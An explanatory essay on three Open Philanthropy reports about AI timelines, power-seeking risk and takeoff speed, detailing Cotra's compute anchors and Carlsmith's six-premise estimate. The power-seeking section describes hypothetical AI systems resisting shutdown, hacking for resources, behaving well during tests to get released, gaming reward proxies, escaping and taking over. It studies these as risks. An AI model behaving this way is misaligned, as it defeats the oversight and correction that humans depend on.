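# How three Open Philanthropy reports on AI timelines, power-seeking and takeoff became shared assumptions

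## The funder, the three reports and the question about their reuse

Between 2020 and 2023, three employees of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation in San Francisco, released long reports about the future of artificial intelligence. Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI might transform the world. Joseph Carlsmith estimated how likely it is that AI systems will seek power over humans and cause a catastrophe by 2070. Tom Davidson estimated how fast AI would go from being able to do a fifth of the world's mental work to being able to do all of it. Other organizations cited the reports, taught them and built on them. They may have done so because the reports had stood up to criticism, or because using a trusted source's numbers was easier than producing their own.

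Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership, begun in 2011, between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and became independent in 2017. It published all three reports before changing its name to Coefficient Giving, which it announced on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Besides AI, it funded work on criminal justice, farm animals, biosecurity, scientific research and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder who led it for many years, wrote in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that it recommended more than $200 million in grants in 2020. It was probably the largest funder that year of AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from advanced AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, writing after Cotra's report came out, credited it in *Biological Anchors* with "probably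 the majority of money in the field".

### Worldview investigations

A foundation that funds both campaigns against caging hens and research on AI has to compare the two, and the comparison depends on beliefs that can't be settled by looking up the answer. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced a new line of work on such beliefs, tentatively named "worldview investigations". Staff would identify debatable views that played a key role in the choice of causes, study the arguments for and against them, and write up the arguments so that outsiders could understand and criticize them. He wanted the views to face "maximal critical scrutiny" and said it would be a major benefit if the work changed the foundation's views or those of people who disagreed with it.

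His example of a debatable view was that there is a nontrivial likelihood of transformative AI by 2036. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky sometimes worded it more loosely. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), he wrote of AI that could bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". The foundation had held its view about 2036 for some time. In a 2024 list of staff writings on AI, Open Philanthropy dates Karnofsky's case for a chance above 10% to 2016, around when it began making AI grants. The investigators were therefore examining a belief their employer had already acted on.

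The work went slowly, and a year after the announcement, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky called it "significantly more challenging than expected". The questions drew on several academic fields but didn't fit the methods of any, so analysts had to learn literatures in which they would never be truly expert and then decide which sub-questions to examine thoroughly. The team had begun with several questions about AI risk but dropped all except the question of whether there is a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades.

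Karnofsky also called the investigations "crucial" for two decisions. The first was how to divide the foundation's capital between "long-termist" giving, which aims to improve the long-run prospects of civilization, and "near-termist" giving, which included GiveWell's top charities. The second was how to choose among causes within the long-termist share. He still thought it reasonably likely that the foundation would put more than half of its capital into long-termist work.

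By early 2021 the team had released three reports on the timing of transformative AI: Cotra's report, Carlsmith's study of how much computing power would match the human brain, and Davidson's forecast based on the history of other technologies. Karnofsky named the risks of transformative AI as the next subject.

### The three reports

The reports that concern us here came out in this order:

- 18 September 2020, the biological anchors report. Cotra asked when someone could afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI system, and she used comparisons with brains and with evolution to estimate how much computation that is. Her median was 2052, in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which means that she gave even odds to an earlier and a later date. She released it as a draft in a Google Drive folder, together with a model written in the programming language Python. Cotra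 (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, announced it on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk.

- 28 April 2021, the power-seeking report. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked whether AI systems that seek power over humans will bring about an existential catastrophe by 2070, that is, destroy humanity's long-term potential. He broke the argument into six premises and arrived at about 5%, a figure he later raised. Carlsmith (2021), in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, released it to a forum of the effective altruism movement as a public Google document. A preprint, a video presentation and an audio version followed.

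- 23 January 2023, the takeoff report. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He calls this interval the takeoff. On the assumption that full automation becomes possible by 2100, he gave about 50% to a takeoff of less than three years. He too began with a draft and a forum post, alongside an interactive website. The research organization GovAI still called it a draft paper when it hosted his talk in March, in *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The version on the funder's own site, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, carries the date 27 June 2023.

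Cotra's 2052 is the median of a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the year in which some level of AI arrives. People usually summarize a timeline by its median, but the median doesn't show how much probability falls on the early years. Two forecasters could share a median of 2050 while one gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2036 and the other gives 2%, so they would answer Karnofsky's question about 2036 quite differently. For the funder's purpose, the early part of the distribution mattered more than the middle.

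Cotra and Davidson both measure the effort of training an AI system in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training a large system takes so many that forecasters write the totals as powers of ten and compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Davidson estimates that the step from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks takes four orders of magnitude more training effort, or 10,000 times as much, after allowing for better algorithms. He considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible, which is a range from ten times to a hundred million times. Such wide uncertainty is normal in this kind of forecasting, but a single year or percentage doesn't show it.

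### Staff work, released as drafts

Open Philanthropy staff wrote all three reports. Alexander wrote that the foundation had "asked" Cotra to produce hers, and one could loosely say it commissioned all three, though that word suggests an outside contractor. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in early 2021, Cotra introduced herself as a Senior Research Analyst at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith put the foundation's name under his own on the title page of his report. Davidson, whom the foundation had hired for the worldview investigations, described his report as part of his work there.

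Karnofsky's original plan allowed contractors and grantees to write such reports, and the foundation later paid for some outside work of this kind. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations* records a grant of $188,558 to Epoch, an organization that studies trends in machine learning. Outsiders also helped with two of the staff reports. The research organization Ought connected its forecasting platform to Cotra's model so that readers could see other people's forecasts for various inputs. Epoch coded Davidson's model and ran the simulations, as it explains in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Both organizations received other grants from Open Philanthropy.

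Cotra invited feedback from LessWrong readers, and anyone with the link could open the folder, but she asked them not to share the report widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for instance by posting its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. She explained that the conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view" and that the report might well contain errors. She had so far put most of her effort into the structure of the framework, and she described the particular estimates as "very much in flux". She had written most of the text before July and had not fully worked in the feedback she had received since. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman, who wrote a report on economic growth for the foundation, reviewed a draft in April 2020, five months before Cotra released the report.

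She asked for care with the numbers, not secrecy, because a chart on social media would be shared without the caveats. Two newsletters linked to her post within four weeks. The links alone did not breach her request, since a newsletter can include a proper summary.

Carlsmith and Davidson were hardly more confident. Carlsmith called the views in his draft personal, "rough" and "unstable", and wrote that he mainly hoped to set out the arguments in a way that would help debate, not to push for a specific number. In the comments under the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he gave a range of 0.1% to 40% around his 5% estimate. Davidson wrote that his probabilities were "not robust".

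By writing "yet", Cotra had left open the possibility that the foundation would later adopt a position. Four years later, when Open Philanthropy listed all three reports among its staff's notable writings on AI, it noted that it still had no institutional view and that its program staff and grantees often disagreed. Anyone who attributed the 2052 or 5% estimate to Open Philanthropy was therefore presenting an employee's view as the foundation's, although its employees had been careful to keep the two separate.

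### Citing, adopting and depending

A link to a report shows that the writer knew of it and thought it relevant, but not whether the writer believed it. People who talk about a report's influence often mean only that others cite it. Well over a hundred forum posts and comments link to the *Draft report on AI timelines*, some as late as 2026. They include summaries, literature reviews, critiques and a staff member's farewell post. By July 2022 people had argued about the biological anchors enough that Aldred (2022) gathered the summaries, responses and rebuttals in one place, in *AI timelines by bio anchors*.

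Adopting the number goes further, because the reader takes 2052, or 5%, as their own estimate. A reader can admire a report without doing this. One early commenter on Cotra's post called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and thought all discussion of the subject should begin with her framework. But the commenter also believed she had set the computation requirements substantially too high, and so expected AI sooner than she did.

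A decision depends on a report if a different answer in the report would have changed the decision. A student who reads Carlsmith, accepts his 5% and goes into AI safety has adopted his number, but if she would have done the same at 1%, her choice of career does not depend on it. Work can also depend on a report without adopting its conclusion. Davidson fed Cotra's distribution of training requirements into his own model and got a median date ten years earlier than hers. He did not adopt her median date, but a mistake in the inputs he took from her would carry over into his results.

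Deference means adopting another person's estimate because of who holds it, without checking the reasoning. Everyone does this much of the time, and it is often sensible, since few readers can audit a long technical report and the model behind it. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a response to the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Karnofsky called Cotra's method the "biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines, which implies that he also took some inputs on trust.

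Others may have reused the three reports because the reports had survived scrutiny, because a ready number from a trusted source was convenient, or both. A citation looks the same in each case, so the answer depends on three other questions. The first is whether the reports changed anyone's plans or grants, or only accompanied decisions that people would have made anyway. The second is what the reviewers examined, since a reviewer can check a calculation without checking the assumptions beneath it. The third is whether people who had been using a number changed theirs when its author revised it or a critic found a fault in it.

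## How the biological anchors report estimated when transformative AI would arrive

Cotra estimated the probability of transformative AI by a given year, up to 2100, as the probability that a developer could afford the computation needed to train it by then.

Cotra had in mind a single trained model that people would copy and use throughout the economy. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she said that such a model would make the economy grow about ten times faster, doubling in two and a half years instead of 25. A "virtual human" that could do remote work about as well and as cheaply as a person would be enough. The single model is a stand-in for transformative AI in general, which might come sooner if several specialized systems together had the same effect, or later if developers could afford the computation but lacked the training data.

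Forecasts of this kind date back to the 1990s. Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and others estimated the computing power of the brain and expected human-level AI between 2010 and 2030, when a computer that powerful would cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra thought they had left out most of the computation needed. A computer as powerful as a brain is of little use without the right program, and finding that program by training takes far more computation than running it.

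### From the brain to a transformative model

The report starts from the brain's computation per second, which Carlsmith had studied in a separate report for the foundation. His central estimate was about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires roughly once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Neurons also process signals internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this would matter only if a neuron did more than a thousand times as much work as a synapse. Carlsmith looked for other sources of computation in the brain and found most of them implausible, though the estimate could still be wrong by a couple of orders of magnitude.

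Cotra then estimated how much computation an AI system would need compared with a brain. Human designs are often worse than natural ones. Cameras are bulkier and more expensive to make than eyes, and solar panels capture sunlight more efficiently than leaves but are far more expensive to make. This suggested that an AI system built in 2020 would need a couple of orders of magnitude more computation than a brain. But a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a human, which might reduce the requirement by one order of magnitude. She settled on ten times the brain's computation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. For a language model, that much data is about three or four words.

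A system's size also determines how much data it needs. Neural networks have parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the network performs well. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, Cotra estimated that a transformative model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She then calculated the training requirement with this formula:

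training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. The model needs K × P^α data points, where K is about 1,700 and α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point.

### Horizon length

The horizon length is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model's prediction of the next word can be checked immediately, so the model's horizon is about a second. A model that plays a ten-minute game and is scored only on whether it wins has a horizon of ten minutes. For an animal under natural selection, the horizon is years, because selection depends on whether the animal reproduces.

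Cotra used a video game to show how this affects the cost. Her example was a model that can learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person, which she took to mean in about an hour, so the horizon is 3,600 seconds. She assumed a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 billion parameters, running on 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. By her formula, it would need about 65 billion data points, each an hour long, and training would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a slightly optimistic price for 2020, that would cost $200 million, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it.

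Nobody knew what horizon a transformative model would need. Cotra thought such a model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and existing training methods fell far short of this. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had been trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. The human ability to learn presumably evolved through selection among animals over whole generations. If training had to work similarly, the horizon might be months or years.

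Developers could also shorten the horizon by rewarding a model early for behavior that has benefits later, as adults praise a child for doing homework. They could break a long chain of reasoning into short steps and train the model on those. Skills learned on short tasks might also carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's system for the game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20.

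A real task mixes skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed fraction of the training data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to those with the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80%, but more than four years if it is 20%.

### Six anchors and their weights

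Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges, each covering three orders of magnitude, and treated each range as a separate hypothesis. She added three more hypotheses that draw on biology in other ways. These six are the "biological anchors", and her weight for each is her probability that it describes the training run needing the least compute to produce transformative AI with 2020 algorithms.

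| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-based model, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 1 to 32 years per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-based model, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
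| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-based model, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Readers who know the report through Epoch AI's visual summary may remember two of the weights reversed, with 15% for short-horizon and 20% for long-horizon.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ in total. That was only about ten times the computation DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its system for playing the strategy game StarCraft. Since machine learning usually needs far more examples than a person does, Cotra multiplied the figure by a thousand. She still gave this anchor little weight, because she reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some wealthy company would probably have built a transformative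 model already.

She applied this argument to every anchor. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train and had not been transformative, so she ruled out requirements below the 10²³ FLOP it used and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions for higher requirements. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. It removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and barely changed the others.

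For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that our average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode, a tiny worm whose brain she estimated to perform 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, their brains together would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

The genome anchor lies between these extremes. Evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and a human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information. Cotra doubted that AI researchers could soon find a similarly compact set of instructions that produces a much larger mind, because no successful AI system worked that way. She found it more plausible that the size of the genome indicates how much a model has to learn over long horizons, and that the model could learn the rest through training that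 takes less compute.

The weights add up to 90% because Cotra started with the anchor that required the most computation and worked down. She thought there was a 90% chance that an evolution-sized amount of computation, or less, would be enough. By her estimate, AlphaStar's training run had used less computation than animal brains perform in a second, yet AlphaStar played StarCraft well, so evolution looked like an inefficient way of producing intelligence. She thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, which left 10% for the evolution anchor. She divided the 80% among the other five anchors largely by judgment.

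The missing 10% represents the possibility that even evolution's total would be too little. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case. The model's probability for 2100 therefore cannot exceed 90%, however fast computers improve.

### Algorithmic progress

These requirements are for training a model with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms reach the same performance with less computation, so the requirements fall each year, and Cotra had to decide how quickly.

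Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was a 2020 study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six leading open-source models from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched the performance of AlexNet, the best model of 2012, and recorded how much computation this took. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less than AlexNet, which meant that the computation needed for the same performance had halved about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also cited commercial software for a type of optimization problem, whose time to solve a standard set of problems had halved about every 13 months. Cotra knew of one other attempt to measure algorithmic progress, a 2013 study of six fields. She did not examine it closely but relied on her adviser Paul Christiano, who thought its results fitted halving times of between 13 and 36 months.

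She then lengthened the halving time to two to three years, depending on the anchor, and capped how far the requirement could fall. Image classification is a narrow task with a clear score, and many researchers compete to improve it. Nobody could directly measure progress towards a transformative model, because nobody had trained one. Such a model might also need advances in several areas at once, such as vision, language and movement. Her reasoning was sensible, but the size of the adjustment was a guess. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes, she wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" about how far to adjust, and that some readers would reasonably shorten the halving time instead. She said she had done "very little research" on this and had spent less time on it than on any other main component of the model.

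The halving time makes a large difference over a few decades. In ten years, the requirement falls about 180-fold if it halves every 16 months, 32-fold if it halves every two years, and tenfold if it halves every three years.

### What a developer could afford

Cotra also assumed that the price of computation would keep falling, halving about every two and a half years until it leveled off at a millionth of its starting price.

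She also expected spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly between 2020 and 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She based the ceiling on earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

The medium-horizon anchor in 2045 shows how these inputs produce a probability. Between 2020 and 2045 the price of computation halves ten times, so a dollar buys about a thousand times as much, or 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 10¹⁷. Spending on one training run would reach $300 billion by 2045, or 1% of a $30 trillion economy, if it doubled every two years from about $300 million in 2025. A developer with that budget could buy 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

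Meanwhile, if the requirement halves every two and a half years, the middle of Cotra's range, it also falls by a factor of about a thousand. The anchor's median then drops from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is exactly what the developer can afford. If this anchor is right, the probability that transformative AI is affordable by 2045 is therefore 50%. The anchor has a weight of 30%, so it adds 15 percentage points to the 2045 total.

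In 2035, ten years earlier, the developer's budget would be only about $9 billion, each dollar would buy a sixteenth as much computation, and training would need 16 times as much of it. The developer would fall short of the median requirement by a factor of about 8,000 and could afford only the lowest requirements in the distribution. Adding up the contributions of all six anchors gives the probability for any year.

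### The resulting forecast

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability passed 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Epoch AI notes that she rounded the 2052 median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a later comparison of forecasts, lists Cotra's best guess as an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, the year in Karnofsky's original question. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, remembered it as roughly 15%. Both figures are above the 10% that the foundation had been assuming since 2016. But Cotra told Filan that she trusted the median most, while the foundation cared more about the early years. She also thought the model gave too much probability to the near future, because it ignores obstacles such as regulation,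 and too little to the distant future, by which time researchers might have found other routes to transformative AI.

### The inputs that move the median

Cotra ranked the brain's computation as the most important number to get right, because it affects every anchor. She ranked horizon length second. The 2045 example roughly shows how much each matters, if we keep its spending path and ignore later economic growth and her limits on algorithmic progress.

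If the brain performs ten times as much computation as Carlsmith estimated, a transformative model needs more computation per second and more parameters, which require more data. The training requirement rises about a hundredfold, which delays the date in the example by about eight years. If the brain performs a tenth of Carlsmith's estimate, the date comes about five years sooner. Horizon length has a larger effect. The developer can afford the training run in about 2036 with the short-horizon median and in about 2060 with the long-horizon median. Keeping Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months would bring the medium-horizon date forward from 2045 to about 2040.

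Cotra's median forecast hardly changed when she gave all six anchors equal weight, or when she used only the three neural-network anchors with equal weights. Weighting all six equally did considerably change the probabilities for the next five or ten years. Astral Codex Ten likewise reports that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days. The anchors that require more compute than this one and those that require less roughly cancel out.

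Errors in the growth rates don't cancel in this way. If algorithms improve faster than Cotra assumed, every anchor becomes affordable sooner, and the error grows each year. Astral Codex Ten therefore calls algorithmic progress the most damaging error in the forecast, even though Cotra had ranked other inputs above it. Her ranking was reasonable given what she knew in 2020, when the plausible horizons ranged from a second to 32 years and the published halving times only from about one year to three. But with so few published estimates, their range was a poor guide to how wrong they could be.

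Besides her best guess, she published a conservative and an aggressive forecast to show how much the answer could change if several inputs were wrong in the same direction. In the conservative forecast, the chance of transformative AI was 2% by 2036 and 60% by 2100, with a median of 2090. In the aggressive one, it was 45% by 2036 and 90% by 2100. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, reran her model with his own inputs in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and got a median of 2030 or earlier for artificial general intelligence, a closely related milestone.

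## How the power-seeking report reached its estimate of 5%

Cotra estimated when transformative AI might arrive but not how dangerous it would be, which was Carlsmith's subject. Carlsmith reached his 5% estimate by assigning a probability to each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplying the probabilities.

### The systems that concern him

Carlsmith defined the dangerous systems by three properties rather than building his argument on "transformative AI", because that term describes an effect on the world and he wanted to describe the cause.

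Advanced capability means that a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. The system doesn't have to be good at everything, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith set this threshold fairly low, so it includes some systems that might not threaten anyone.

Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A thermostat doesn't do this. Neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it writes the plan to promote some objective.

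A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world is broad enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's system for the board game Go, plans its moves, but its model covers only the board.

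### Why such a system might seek power

Carlsmith calls behavior misaligned if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives rather than a lack of skill. In a 2022 talk at Harvard, Carlsmith compared an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who cleverly steals the company's money, and only the second is misaligned.

An AI system's misaligned behavior can do harm even if the system isn't seeking power. Suppose a system supplies electricity to two towns, and a flaw in its objectives leads it to cut off one of them during certain storms. The town might suffer badly, but engineers could find the fault and correct it. They would have a much harder time if the system hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted being disconnected. Unlike a crashed plane or a melted reactor, such a system could try to stop people from repairing the damage.

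The instrumental argument explains why a system might do such things even though nobody gave it power as a goal. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents achieve many kinds of objectives. A system will usually do better at whatever it is trying to do if it keeps running, keeps its present objectives, becomes more capable and has more resources. A system that plans will look for ways to achieve its objective, and a strategically aware one can recognize that gaining power is one of them. If its objective is flawed, we should therefore expect it to seek power in some circumstances unless something prevents it. This idea is called instrumental convergence because agents with different goals converge on the same means.

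His main experimental example is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI ran in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded one team of AI players for staying hidden and the other for finding them. Neither team was rewarded for touching the blocks and ramps, yet both learned to seize them, and the hiders learned to lock them in place so that the seekers couldn't use them. This shows that training can teach AI systems to seize resources even when nobody directly rewards them for it. But as he acknowledges, the world was very simple and it isn't clear that the players were planning. OpenAI also wasn't trying to discourage the behavior, whereas the developer of a powerful system presumably would.

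One objection is that many people show little interest in power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort is so unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a check for a billion dollars. Others object that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and AI systems will have a different history. He answers that his argument rests on the usefulness of power, which doesn't depend on how an agent came about, rather than on a comparison with humans.

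He takes more seriously the possibility that developers will penalize any power-seeking they see during training, and that the resulting systems might never consider such plans. He doubts this would be easy, since the system would have to understand that power would help it and consistently ignore this when planning. But he presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false, and lists it among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

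Other researchers have tried to prove versions of the claim mathematically. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Carlsmith mentions such work only in passing and argues informally, so his case could still hold if the theorems fail. It would then have to rest on plausibility and on examples like the hide-and-seek game.

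### The six premises

The table gives the premises in plain words, with the probabilities from 2021. "Such systems" are systems with all three properties.

| By 2070 | Probability if all earlier premises hold | Probability of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
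| 4. Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith spends the least effort on the timeline. His 65% is a personal forecast that draws on several Open Philanthropy investigations. The first figure he cites is from Cotra's model, which gave more than 65% to transformative AI by 2070. He also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for the first artificial general intelligence was 2038, and a survey of AI experts whose answers varied so much with the wording of the question that he advises against giving them much weight. The power-seeking report therefore depends partly on Cotra's biological anchors report, and an error in her timeline could carry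 over into the 5%.

His main reason for accepting the second premise is that planning and a broad understanding of the world are useful for running companies, designing experiments and much else that people want to automate. Developers might also find that the most efficient way to build a capable system gives it these properties, or the properties might emerge unintentionally in training. He leaves a 20% chance that the premise is false because he distrusts such intuitions. Self-driving cars in 2021 managed with very little general grasp of what was going on around them, though people might have expected them to need it. Collections of specialized systems might similarly perform most of the tasks that people want to automate.

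The third premise is about the technical problem. Developers usually train a system on a stand-in for what they want, and the system may satisfy the stand-in without doing what they want. When researchers rewarded an AI system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, it drove in circles and kept hitting the same blocks. Even a perfect measure of success might not be enough. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, a system may learn to look for green arrows, and it will go to the wrong place when the arrow is somewhere else. A system that understands its situation might also behave well during tests so that it gets released.

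These problems led Carlsmith to expect that it would be very difficult to build a system that never seeks power under any circumstances. He still gave the premise only 40%, because developers just need a system that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually encounters. They can restrict its abilities, monitor it, give it only short-term goals or keep it away from situations they haven't tested. He thought that training against visible power-seeking might also help a lot.

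Even if safe systems are much harder to build, developers could refuse to release unsafe ones. To explain why some wouldn't, Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. During a pandemic or a close election, someone would use them despite the danger, and rivals who held back would lose out. He put the probability of failures costing over $1 trillion, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, at 65%. He didn't put it higher largely because smaller failures would serve as warnings, and because companies and governments have strong incentives to avoid losses on this scale.

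An AI disaster could cause a trillion dollars of damage and still fall far short of ending human control. AI systems trying to gain power would need computers, money and often factories or laboratories, and people would be trying to stop them, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Governments might ban whole classes of systems after a bad enough accident. Carlsmith thought such a response could well succeed, but he also pointed to climate change, where decades of warnings had not been enough. He put the chance that a disaster of this size would lead to humans losing control completely at 40%. Many competing systems could together push humans aside, so this outcome would not require a single system to take over the world.

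Carlsmith gave 95% to the last premise, that an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe, and said he had not thought about it very much. The premise would be false if the AI systems that took over went on to create a good future.

### Multiplying the probabilities

Multiplying the six figures gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. The multiplication is valid only because each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The 40% for the fifth premise, for example, is his estimate of the chance that humanity will lose power by 2070 if AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage, not the overall chance. A reader who filled in that row with an overall guess about AI takeover would count the doubts about the first four premises twice.

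The total is sensitive to modest changes. If we raise only the two 40% premises, to 57%, and leave the other four alone, it doubles:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.57 × 0.65 × 0.57 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

Lowering the same two premises to 28% halves the estimate, to about 2.5%. Raising each of the first five premises by ten percentage points brings the estimate to about 12%, and lowering each by ten points brings it to about 2%. Few people could say with confidence whether an unprecedented disaster has a 40% or a 57% chance of getting out of control.

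New evidence for the third or fifth premise could raise the estimate most, because these have the lowest probabilities, at 40% each. If either were certain to be true, the estimate would rise to 13%. Certainty that the timeline premise is true would raise it to 8%, while certainty that the last premise is true would add only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. To address the objection that multiplying the probabilities of many stages biases the total downward, he reduced the argument to three premises in an appendix. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He did not think this ruled out much bias, since he had become used to thinking in terms of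 the original six premises.

### Quoting the total without the steps

The 5% estimate allows for a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070, and a further chance that nobody will have much reason to. If the systems are feasible and the incentives to build them are strong, Carlsmith's figures imply a risk of about 10%, so quoting 5% as the danger of building them understates his estimate by about half.

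People can also agree on the total but disagree about the premises. Suppose one reader gives 80% to the third premise and 20% to the fifth, because she thinks the technical problem is very hard but trusts governments to respond in time. Another reader reverses the two numbers. Both get Carlsmith's 5.1%, but the first has more reason to pay for research on making AI systems safe, and the second for preparations to contain an accident. A funder who knows only that both believe 5% can't tell which kind of work to support.

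Someone who has adopted only the total also cannot easily revise it. If new evidence suggests that systems of this kind will arrive sooner, or that training removes most power-seeking, the reader needs to know which premise it affects and what probability that premise had before. Without the premises and their probabilities, the reader can only keep the 5% or wait for Carlsmith to change it, as he did in 2022, when he raised it to more than 10%. Readers can also reuse the premises without adopting the total. In an appendix, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises and notes that the two sets are closely related but not identical.

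### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate covers the period up to 2070. Carlsmith chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right, but the main argument doesn't depend on that date. He notes that a later date would raise the probability.

The 5% also covers only one route to catastrophe, not the total risk from AI. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments that AI could be catastrophic, only one of which is about power-seeking. Carlsmith leaves out cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, or in which flawed objectives lead to disaster without any attempt to gain power. Some power-seeking catastrophes also fall outside his six premises. A system might escape before its developers release it, or someone might build one out of scientific curiosity despite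 little incentive to do so. He therefore calls the product of the premises' probabilities a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. He doesn't discuss what anyone could do to reduce the risk or how such work compares with other causes.

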